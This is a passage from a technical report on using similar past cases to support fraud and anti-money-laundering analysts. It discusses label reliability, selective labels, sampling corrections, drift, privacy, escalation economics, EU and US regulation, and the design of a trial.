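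Disputes are imperfect evidence too. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that cardholders sometimes do not notice fraud, and that some chargebacks are unrelated to fraud. In money laundering, the record is usually an officer's suspicion. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) notes that the accuracy of some methods for labelling such transactions is unclear.

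| Record in the case base | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed or denied the payment | What the customer said when asked | Whether the customer was honest and remembered correctly |
| Chargeback | The cardholder disputed the payment | Whether the dispute was about fraud |
| No dispute after the waiting period | Nobody complained in time | Whether the cardholder overlooked a fraud |
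| Analyst's decision without confirmation | An analyst's opinion | Whether the analyst was right |
| Automatic refusal | The model gave a high score | Whether the payment was fraudulent |
| Suspicious-activity report | An officer found grounds for suspicion | Whether a crime took place |

Weerts and colleagues recommend giving unverified cases their own colour on the neighbour plot. Showing the analyst what kind of record each point is based on would be even better, because a phone call to the customer deserves more weight than a colleague's guess.

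The tool should also count cards or customers rather than payments, because one investigation can produce several outcomes. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators who find a stolen card typically check all its recent payments. Suppose 8 of an alert's 20 neighbours are frauds, but 6 of those 8 were made with the same card. If the other 14 neighbours all come from different cards, 3 of the 15 cards are fraudulent, which is a rate of 20% rather than 40%.

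### Refused payments have no outcome

When an institution refuses a payment, it usually never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can affect a large share of the data. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eBay data from February 2026 that contained about 2.06 million approved transactions with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without.

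Suppose a merchant's analysts have reviewed 200 orders resembling the $900 camera, and 30 of them (15%) were really fraudulent. The analysts declined 40 orders, of which 15 were frauds and 25 were honest. They approved the other 160, and cardholders later reported 15 of those as fraud. The merchant can't tell the two kinds of declined order apart, so it has to choose how to count them:

| Way of counting | Frauds | Orders | Share of frauds |
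|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, which nobody knows | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Leave out declined orders | 15 | 160 | 9.4% |
| Treat declined orders as fraud | 55 | 200 | 27.5% |

The last figure is above the level, about 21%, at which declining an order starts to save the merchant money. An analyst who sees it will probably decline the next similar order. That order will then enter the case base as another fraud, giving later analysts more reason to decline similar orders.

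Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, measured a similar loop in a model trained on more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large bank. They retrained the model month by month, treating every application that earlier versions had flagged as if it were a confirmed fraud. Each time, they set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants, but the data they used to set it contained the same false labels. From the first round to the fourth, the share of honest applicants that the model actually flagged roughly tripled. Pombal and colleagues write that reusing flagged cases like this is common practice.

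Officers reviewing money laundering alerts seldom learn that they were wrong, so a mistaken dismissal can stay in the case base indefinitely and give them a reason to dismiss similar alerts.

Random audits can break the loop. Deng proposes auditing a random sample of the decisions that an institution would otherwise automate, with a known probability of selecting each one. A merchant could do the same with declined orders. If a senior analyst audited 8 of the 40 at random, about 3 would be fraudulent. Each audited order stands for five, so the merchant would estimate 15 frauds among the declined orders and 30 among all 200, which is the true number. However, 8 audits are too few for a reliable estimate, and more audits take up more of the analysts' time. In Deng's simulations, sparse auditing delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while intensive auditing eventually increased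 the total workload.

The selection of cases has to be random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a model only on investigators' findings, which over-represent risky payments, and tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom check. This standard statistical correction made the model's alerts less precise, apparently because a payment's chance of being checked was too closely tied to its chance of being fraudulent.

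Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. Qu and colleagues trained a system partly on blocked transactions, estimating whether each was fraudulent mainly from the newest risk model's score. When the system was set to catch 80% of fraudulent spending, 55% of the spending it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a version trained only on approved transactions. Such estimates can evidently help train a model, but they don't belong on a neighbour plot, because a point coloured by a model's score would look like independent evidence for that score.

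### Recent outcomes are incomplete

Outcomes also take time to become known. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) found that a real system blocked about 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders sometimes reported frauds weeks later, and *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that chargebacks can take months.

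A delay in learning the outcomes of past cases does little harm if it affects all cases equally. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that estimates are then only out of date, but that they become biased if which outcomes have arrived depends on the model's decision or on the outcome itself. This happens in card fraud because a single complaint can establish a fraud before the waiting period is over, while a legitimate payment may not count as legitimate until then.

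Suppose customers made 100 similar payments last week, 15 of them fraudulent, and investigators have confirmed 10 of the frauds so far. The true fraud share is 15%. If the tool treats the other 90 payments as legitimate, it will show 10%. If it leaves them out, it will show 100%, and doing this routinely would make fraud look far too common in any recent pattern.

The tool should therefore calculate the share only from payments whose waiting period is over, and display recent confirmed frauds separately as an early warning. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits how long the delay can be (*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021). Waiting for the deadline gives the most complete outcomes but also the oldest ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues faced the same trade-off in training. They trained one model on recent investigations and another on older, complete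 outcomes, then averaged their outputs. This produced more precise alerts than training one model on everything together.

### Equal numbers of frauds and legitimate cases

If developers reuse an undersampled training set as the case base, the neighbours will greatly exaggerate the risk.

Suppose a merchant has 100,000 reviewed orders with reliable outcomes, 15,000 of them fraudulent. It keeps all the frauds and a random 15,000 of the 85,000 legitimate orders. The fraction of legitimate orders kept, β, is 15/85, or about 0.18. For an ordinary alert, where 15% of similar orders in the full set were fraudulent, about half of the neighbours in the reduced set will be frauds.

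The correction is to count each legitimate neighbour as 1/β orders, here about 5.67. With F fraudulent and L legitimate neighbours,

corrected share = F / (F + L/β).

| Frauds among 20 neighbours | Share on the plot | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15% |
| 12 | 60% | 21% |
| 14 | 70% | 29% |
| 16 | 80% | 41% |

Declining the order would make financial sense only if at least 13 of the 20 neighbours were frauds. If the case base drew on all payments, of which perhaps 0.2% are fraudulent, even 14 frauds among 20 would mean a risk of less than half a percent. When the tool weights neighbours by distance, it should also multiply each legitimate neighbour's weight by 1/β.

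Developers apply this same correction to scores after undersampling. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives it from Bayes' rule, and *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) applies a similar one to the counts of cases in a tree's leaf. The correction assumes that the developers discarded legitimate cases at random. If they kept mainly those that looked suspicious, the share kept varies with the type of case, and no single value of β is right for every alert.

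*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that the formula, when used on scores, also doesn't fix errors from other sources. The same is true when it is used on neighbours, where the main source of error is the small number of cases. If one of the 14 frauds had been legitimate, the corrected share would have fallen from 29% to 25%. The neighbours are also less similar to the alert than they would be in the full history. For example, 10 frauds and 10 legitimate orders from the balanced set represent about 67 orders in the full history, so the tool has to look further from the alert to find 20.

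Some developers instead balance the classes with SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic frauds by blending the data of real ones. Liu found that the formula does not work for models trained this way, because SMOTE changes what frauds look like as well as how many there are. Synthetic frauds have no real outcomes, so an institution should keep them out of the case base.

### Shrinking a very large history

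The safest approach is to count outcomes in the full history and use a sample only to choose which cases to display. That may take too much computation if the tool has to calculate SHAP values for every case. Weerts and colleagues suggest using a sample or a set of prototypes, which are cases chosen to represent many others. They warn that either could mislead analysts, and they leave the effect of over- and undersampling on analysts' decisions to later research.

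A random sample of past cases preserves the proportions but can lose rare schemes. If a history contains 40 examples of one kind of fraud, a 5% sample will contain two on average and none about 13% of the time. Sampling each known type of fraud separately would prevent this, but the tool would then need to correct for the different sampling rates.

Prototypes can cover rare schemes efficiently, but the number of fraudulent prototypes near an alert doesn't reliably indicate the fraud rate, because one prototype might represent 400 ordinary purchases and another only three unusual ones. The tool should therefore show how many orders each prototype represents and how many were fraudulent, such as "400 orders, 60 of them fraudulent". A real order also makes a better prototype than an average of several, because an analyst can look up what happened to it.

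### When old cases stop being relevant

Concept drift can make even a large and accurate case base misleading. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a model trained on the latest week of card payments detected fraud better than one trained on eight days of payments that ended a week earlier. No real system could use the first model, because the outcomes of those payments would not yet be known.

Larger changes can happen from month to month. In April 2026, with eBay's existing model set to catch 80% of fraudulent spending, 61% of the spending it would have blocked was fraudulent. In May, only 19% was. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud. An analyst who relied on April's cases in May could have trusted the model's alerts far too much.

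An institution can allow for this by widening the uncertainty as cases age. Deng does so for automated decisions by adding a margin to the estimated error rate, which grows with the average age of the evidence. To do the same for neighbours, the institution would have to choose how fast it assumes a fraud share can drift, such as up to half a percentage point a week. If an alert's neighbours are 20 weeks old on average and 15% were frauds, today's share could be from 5% to 25%. That range includes the 21% at which the merchant's best decision changes, so the analyst would need newer evidence.

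### What to update when the model changes

Banks retrain their models to keep up with drift, and the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe does so every day. Each new version makes the stored SHAP values obsolete. Suppose the old model added 170 points to the camera order's score because the account was two days old, while the new model adds 90 points for the account's age and 80 for an unfamiliar device. If the tool compares a new order's SHAP values with those stored from the old model, a past order with exactly the same data will appear to be about 113 points away (√(80² + 80²)), when the distance should be zero.

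Leaf positions cause a more obvious problem because retraining builds new trees. The seventh leaf of the new model's first tree is unrelated to the seventh leaf of the old model's first tree. Retraining also changes what the numbers in a neural network's hidden layers mean. If a tool uses any of these measures, the institution has to run the whole case base through the new model before analysts start receiving its alerts.

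Calculating SHAP values for all past cases takes fairly little compute with tree-based models. For other models, the tool could first find a few hundred cases with similar feature values and calculate SHAP values only for those. But this shortcut would miss cases that the model scored for the same reasons despite very different data, which are the cases that SHAP distance is meant to find.

The tool should keep each transaction's own data as they were at the time. An account that was two days old when its owner bought a camera may be three years old today, and a tool that looked up its current age would no longer match the purchase with others from new accounts. The tool should also keep the original score. A false alarm from last year's model is still useful evidence about the transaction, but today's model might not have flagged it.

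### Why unseen cases are better evidence

To judge whether the current model tends to be right about orders like the camera order, an analyst needs its scores for similar orders it wasn't trained on. A model partly memorises its training cases, so its record on them overstates its accuracy on new orders. Suppose last year's model wrongly flagged 14 honest orders that resembled the camera order. This year's model was trained on those orders and their outcomes, and it flags only 4 of them. It may have learned a better rule or just memorised the other ten outcomes. Its scores for new orders of the same kind would show which.

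The most natural source of unseen cases is the period after the training data ends. If the training data runs to the end of June and outcomes take a month to settle, an analyst working in early November can use cases from July, August and September. These are also the most recent cases with settled outcomes, so drift affects them least. However, there may be hardly any such cases soon after the model is retrained.

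With a random forest, the tool can reduce this shortage by scoring each training case using only the trees that did not train on it. For other models, the institution can hold back a random portion of the older cases, which leaves a little less data for training. Cases the model trained on still have real outcomes, so they remain useful for estimating how common fraud is among similar orders. The tool should mark them so that analysts don't treat the model's success on them as proof that it can be trusted.

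### New schemes and imitation

When a new kind of fraud first appears, the tool has no similar past frauds to show. In their 2026 test on a payment company's data, Tan and colleagues found a burst of 206 low-value frauds in a single week. Their system received outcomes only after two weeks, so a case base on the same schedule would have contained none of these frauds during the attack. A conventional model missed much of the burst, and regular retraining raised the share it caught by only 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given each customer's own recent transactions, caught 38 percentage points more than the conventional model. The customer's own history may therefore be more useful than other customers' cases when a scheme is new.

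When a fraud scheme is new, the most similar past cases can be its own earlier transactions, wrongly marked legitimate. *FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) describes a card used for 66 payments in one day, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart. Most went to the same small merchant. The financial institution originally considered the payments honest and later confirmed that they were fraud. If an analyst had looked at the time for cases similar to the last payment, the nearest would probably have been the earlier ones, all marked legitimate.

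FraudGuess found the card without using fraud labels. It calculates four figures for each card: the number of payments, the number of different amounts, the number of different time gaps between payments, and the median amount. It then plots these figures in pairs, and a person marks small groups of cards that lie far from the rest. For example, if a card has many payments but few different time gaps between them, the payments are probably automated.

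The method revealed three unfamiliar patterns in a data set of millions of transactions. Experts confirmed that the first, repeated $0.99 payments, was fraud and judged the second, rapid payments of small round amounts, highly suspicious. They could not decide about the third, in which cards made bursts of payments of varying amounts, about one a second in the published example. Cordeiro and colleagues do not report how many legitimate cards a user would have to examine to find such patterns, so it is unclear how much work the method takes.

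An institution could run a search like this alongside the neighbour tool and correct the case base whenever it confirms a new scheme. The tool can also warn the analyst when even the closest cases are unusually far away, because twenty legitimate neighbours are weak evidence that the alert is legitimate if none of them is much like it.

A distance warning won't catch a fraudster who imitates ordinary customers, because the fraudster's transactions closely resemble legitimate past cases. Detecting this fraud requires information that the comparison doesn't use, such as a link to a known stolen account.

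Fraudsters also change whatever gives them away. Pombal and colleagues simulated this by adding two features that helped detect fraud in the training data but became useless afterwards. The models that had looked best lost much of their advantage because they had relied on the new features and neglected other useful patterns. SHAP distance would have the same weakness, since it gives the most influence to the features the model relies on most.

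### Other customers' data

The similar cases shown to an analyst are other people's transactions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an institution to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and an analyst judging a camera order rarely needs to know who placed a similar order in the past. Tan and colleagues removed personal identifiers from the histories given to their models but kept details such as the amount, payment method and destination.

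Masking details only on the screen doesn't affect retrieval if the tool calculates distances from the full data, but it can prevent the analyst from checking the comparison. If the tool rounds amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 both appear as $10,000, and the analyst can't see that they fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the model. In the published FraudGuess data, Cordeiro and colleagues replaced card and merchant identifiers with codes and disguised the month and year, but left amounts and times of day intact. An analyst could still see that one card kept paying the same merchant, but not that the merchant was notorious or that the case was three years old.

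The tool can often describe how a past case relates to the alert instead of showing the underlying data. "Same delivery address as the alert" or "nine weeks before the alert" gives the analyst enough to compare the cases without revealing the address or date. Replacing identifying details with codes does not by itself make a case anonymous, because someone may still recognise the customer from an unusual amount at an exact time.

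A filter on access rights, like the one in the system Torres and colleagues designed, protects confidential reports but can distort the neighbourhood. If an analyst isn't allowed to see past cases that led to suspicious-activity reports, the remaining neighbours will look more innocent than they should. The tool could include the hidden cases in the overall share, but with only a few neighbours, the share might reveal that the bank had reported a particular customer. For small neighbourhoods, it may be better to send the alert to someone who is allowed to see all the cases.

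## How should similar cases fit into the review of alerts?

Without a direct test of how similar cases affect fraud analysts' decisions, an institution that wants to use them has to start with the merchant experiments, studies of other tasks and its own calculations, and then run a trial.

### Which alerts should get the display?

Suppose a merchant's analysts review 1,000 orders a day. With the score alone, the analysts studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues averaged 51 seconds per order, including time for escalations. At that speed, reviewing the 1,000 orders takes about 14 hours. SHAP lists added 16 seconds per order. A neighbour display has more to read, so a reasonable guess is that it would add 20 seconds.

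| Orders that get the display | Number per day | Extra work per day | Average per order in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 20 s |
| Those where neighbours could change the decision | 300 | 1.7 hours | 6 s |
| Those an analyst asks about | 100 | 0.6 hours | 2 s |

At $30 an hour, 20 seconds of an analyst's time costs 17 cents. Missing a $200 fraud costs the merchant $600, so showing similar cases would pay for itself if it prevented one such miss in every 3,600 orders. The wage cost is therefore a weak reason not to show them every time. Delay is a stronger reason, because orders will pile up unless the merchant adds most of another analyst's working hours. Two more escalations per hundred orders, at ten minutes each, would add a further 12 seconds to the average time per order.

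The guess could also be too high. *Instance-level explanations for fraud detection* reports that two explanation dashboards dramatically sped up an insurance team's filtering of possible frauds. But checking an insurance policy presumably takes longer than checking a camera order, so there is more time to save.

Neighbours are worth reading only if they could change the decision. For this merchant, they would have to move the risk across the break-even point of about 21%, where the odds of fraud are 0.8 to 3, or 0.27. If strong evidence from neighbours can triple the odds or cut them to a third, it can change the best decision only for orders with a risk between 8% and 44%, so those orders should get the display automatically. The institution has to define this range by the fraud rate it has observed at each score, not by the raw scores. The factor of three is an assumption, which the institution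 can check against past orders.

Letting analysts choose when to see similar cases would save the most time, but those who need them most may not ask. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people skipped explanations that took too much effort to check. In another study they cite, less experienced child-welfare workers stayed closer to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior workers did more screening of their own. A sensible compromise is to show similar cases automatically inside the range and let analysts request them with a button outside it. The tool could also show them for a random 2% of the other orders to check whether the range is too narrow. Nobody has tested this arrangement with fraud analysts.

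### Should the analyst commit to a view first?

For orders with the automatic display, the analyst could review the data and the score, click "approve", "decline" or "unsure", and only then see the neighbours. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which steps that made people slow down and think improved their reliance on AI, although people disliked the extra effort. If the extra click took three seconds, it would add 15 minutes a day across 300 orders.

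Recording the analyst's first view also lets the institution see whether the similar cases changed it and whether the change was for the better. But people may defend an answer once they have given it. The "unsure" button should reduce this. If the tool requires written reasons, it should require them from analysts who keep their answer as well as those who change it. The effect on fraud analysts is unknown, so the institution could ask for a first view on a random half of these orders and compare the results.

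### How many cases, and what if none is close?

The tool could plot 20 cases, about as many as the simulated users needed, and open the two or three closest in full.

Twenty similar cases are too few to estimate the fraud share reliably. If 3 of 20 were frauds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 36%, which could justify either approving or declining. With 30 frauds among 200 cases, the interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, and its upper end is just below break-even. But the 200th case is less similar to the alert than the 20th. The tool could calculate the share from every settled case within a fixed distance, up to a few hundred, and show the interval next to it.

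To set that distance, the institution can take several thousand past orders with settled outcomes and retrieve each one's neighbours from earlier cases. It then groups the orders by the distance to their 20th neighbour and checks whether, within each group, orders with more fraudulent neighbours were more often fraudulent themselves. The limit is the distance beyond which this no longer holds. A simpler rule, such as a warning for the most distant 5% of orders, would produce 50 warnings a day in this queue even if the neighbours were informative at every distance.

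When too few cases fall within the limit, the tool should leave the share blank and show a message such as "Only 3 past orders are close to this one, too few to estimate the risk." Filling the plot with distant cases would hide this shortage. A lack of close cases is not evidence of fraud, because honest customers also make unusual purchases. The analyst has to rely on the order's own details. The institution can collect these orders each week and search them for new fraud schemes.

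The limit has to apply to each kind of distance separately. An order might have hundreds of neighbours by SHAP distance and none by feature values. In that case, the model has often raised scores for the same reasons, but never for an order that looked like this one, so its past record may not apply to this order.

### Two sets of neighbours side by side

Feature-value and model-based neighbours are different kinds of evidence, so each set should have its own column showing its fraud share and count of confirmed outcomes.

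According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the merchant's analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier transactions, which is similar to the model-based column. One analyst also wanted all the important points in one window, without scrolling. This supports using a compact display that names only a few differences between the alert and each past case.

SHAP distance suits the model-based column because the tool can break it down by feature. For each neighbour, the tool can show the two features whose SHAP values differ most from the alert's, since these differences affect the model's score most. It should also show one feature whose recorded values are far apart but whose SHAP values are nearly equal. That difference has little effect on the score, but the analyst may know that it matters. A last line can list relevant facts missing from the data, such as whether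 anyone has phoned the customer.

Take the $900 camera again. Suppose the two sets have no order in common and a typical order in each looks like this, with SHAP values in brackets:

| | Today's order | Feature-value neighbour | SHAP neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $900 (+215) | $895 (+120) | $2,600 (+221) |
| Account age | 2 days (+170) | 19 days (+40) | 1 day (+174) |
| Sent to billing address | Yes (−25) | Yes (−25) | Yes (−25) |
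| Score | 560 | 335 | 570 |
| Frauds in the set | | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The feature-value neighbours suggest a 10% fraud risk, which favours approving the order, while the SHAP neighbours suggest 40%, which favours declining it. If both groups had the same underlying fraud rate, a gap this large would still occur about one time in fifteen. Chance could therefore explain the gap, but the named differences explain it better.

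Most of the merchant's accounts are years old, so on the feature-value scale an account age of 19 days is almost the same as two days. The model treats these ages very differently, and it also counts a high price as riskier on a newer account, so the accounts in the first set are too old to be good matches. The purchases in the second set, the SHAP neighbours, are too expensive. They cost almost three times as much as the camera, but this changes the price's SHAP value by only six points.

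The tool can correct for both by counting settled orders of $800 to $1,000 from accounts no more than two days old. If it finds 120 such orders and 20 were fraudulent, the risk is about 17%, with an interval from 11% to 24%. The tool should choose these conditions from the differences it has named, so that an analyst can't adjust them to fit a hunch.

### When to escalate

At 17%, approving the camera is slightly better than declining it, but the interval includes the break-even point. Whether to escalate depends on how much a correct answer is worth. With the merchant's costs, and p as the risk of fraud, escalating saves on average

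expected saving = price × the smaller of 3p and 0.8(1 − p).

For the camera, 3p is 0.50 and 0.8(1 − p) is 0.67, so the expected saving is $450. For a $40 phone case with the same risk, it is $20. Both are more than the $5 or so that ten minutes of work costs, so by this formula the merchant should escalate far more than the 2.2% of orders that its analysts escalated with the score alone. The formula overstates the savings because it assumes that senior analysts are always right and that honest customers don't mind waiting. Senior analysts' time is also limited. If they can take 20 orders a day, the merchant should send them the ones with the largest expected savings, using a dollar cut-off that about 20 orders a day exceed.

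When the two sets point to different decisions, an analyst should therefore escalate only if the corrected count doesn't settle the matter and the expected saving is above the cut-off. The camera case meets these conditions. In the phone case, the analyst should take the cheaper risk and approve the transaction. Amarasinghe and colleagues learned that managers often tell analysts what to prioritise, and the expected pace may change around events such as Black Friday. Managers should be able to move the cut-off at such times, and the tool should record when they do.

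A phone call can't settle a laundering alert. When the sets of similar cases conflict on one, the best available check is probably a second officer's opinion or a question to the customer about the transfer.

### Recording and reviewing the tool's errors

A tool that shows similar past cases should give each one a stable identifier, a timestamp, a source type and an access label, as Torres and colleagues do for their evidence. For each alert, it should also save the model version, the distance measure, the cases in the order shown, their outcomes as recorded at the time of the review, the analyst's first view and the final decision. If a case recorded as legitimate later proves fraudulent, a reviewer can then see that the analyst acted on a wrong record.

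Reviews should start with the orders on which analysts changed their minds. Suppose that in one quarter they switched 100 orders from "decline" to "approve" after seeing similar past cases, and 12 proved fraudulent. If all the orders had the same price, approving the 88 honest ones saved about 70 times that price (88 × 0.8), while the frauds cost 36 times that price (12 × 3), so the changes saved money overall. The institution can judge switches from "approve" to "decline" only by auditing a random sample of the refused orders.

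Some analysts would have changed their minds after a second look even without seeing similar cases. To measure how often this happens, the tool can sometimes ask for a first view and then a final decision without showing any similar cases in between.

Reviewers need to identify the cause of each bad switch, because the remedies differ. If a past case was recorded with the wrong outcome, the case base needs correcting. If the neighbours were irrelevant, the distance measure needs to change. If the neighbours were relevant but the analyst misread them, the display or the training needs to change.

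### What the law requires

Many of the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act includes systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 ordinarily exclude anti-money-laundering systems too, unless they are tied to credit scoring. Under the same draft, a whole system is high-risk if any of its functions is, so a fraud tool that also assessed creditworthiness could lose its exemption.

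Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). It therefore doesn't cover a tool that only detects fraud. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

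The General Data Protection Regulation has no such exemption for fraud tools. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent (quoted in Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2024). Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Refusing one camera order may not be significant enough, but closing a bank account probably is.

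A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an analyst is involved. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that it falls outside only if the person actually intervenes and has real authority to decide. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An institution whose analysts almost always follow the fraud score may face a similar argument. Records of when and why analysts overruled the score would help show that their review was real.

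Anti-money-laundering law is more specific. Article 76 of the EU's new regulation allows automated and AI-based decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" in some of them, including decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse an occasional transaction or change the level of checks on a customer (Springlex, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024). The article does not list dismissing an alert. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The article also limits such systems to data gathered through customer checks under the regulation, which could restrict what a bank uses to compare cases. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to the compliance-software company Zyphe (2026).

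The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on monitoring in June 2026 and planned to finish them by the end of the year. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), the guidelines would require monitoring to be explainable, regularly tested and documented. Banks could close alerts automatically only if the analysis found nothing suspicious. They would also have to document and validate any material change to their analytical methods, which could include switching distance measures.

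In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring its performance and documenting its limits, and mentions interpretability measures as one way to check a model's design. Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still do so for unsafe practices or violations of law.

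The US guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. A neighbour tool that estimates a fraud share probably meets this definition, but a simple search for past cases may not. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that reads the cases. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

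Similar cases could support a meaningful review, but none of these rules requires an institution to show them to analysts.

### The trial to run

An institution can test the tool on past orders with settled outcomes, comparing four displays. All four include the order's data and the score.

| Display | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Score alone | How analysts perform without past cases |
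| Score and random past cases | Whether seeing any past cases changes decisions |
| Score and feature-value neighbours | Whether cases that look similar help more than random ones |
| Score and model-based neighbours | Whether cases scored for similar reasons help more than ones that look similar |

The random cases work like the placebo explanations in the merchant experiment, but they also remind analysts of the base rate, because about 15% of them will be frauds. If they improve decisions as much as the neighbours do, a line of text stating the base rate might work just as well. All three sets should be labelled "past cases", so that analysts don't discount the random ones in advance.

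The sample of orders needs to have the real fraud rate of 15%. Approved orders alone would contain too few frauds, so the sample also has to include declined orders whose true outcomes an audit has established. For each order, the tool may retrieve only cases whose outcomes the institution knew on the day of the order.

Each analyst should use all four displays in blocks of about 50 orders, with the blocks randomly sequenced for each person. This avoids the fixed sequence that made the merchant results hard to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a practice period with each display, followed by feedback, before measurement begins. They found that at least some analysts had checked the explanations more carefully than they might have in live work, so the instructions should ask analysts to work at their usual speed.

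The institution should use percent dollar regret, which weighs mistakes by their cost, as its main measure, and count decision time and escalation separately. It should also report results for orders whose similar past cases suggested the wrong decision, since an average could hide serious overreliance on those cases.

A trial with about 75 frauds per display, as in the merchant experiment, has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the share of frauds caught rises by about 22 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 49% to 60% would require about 317 frauds, or some 2,100 orders, per display. Reviewing the orders for all four displays would take roughly 155 hours, or 52 hours for each of three analysts. A reliable result for regret may take longer, because a few expensive orders can dominate regret and make it vary more than the number of frauds caught.

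The institution should decide in advance how large a saving would justify the extra time, and adopt a set of neighbours only if it saves at least that much compared with both the score alone and the random cases. If both sets pass, a second trial can test whether showing them side by side is better than showing only the cheaper one.
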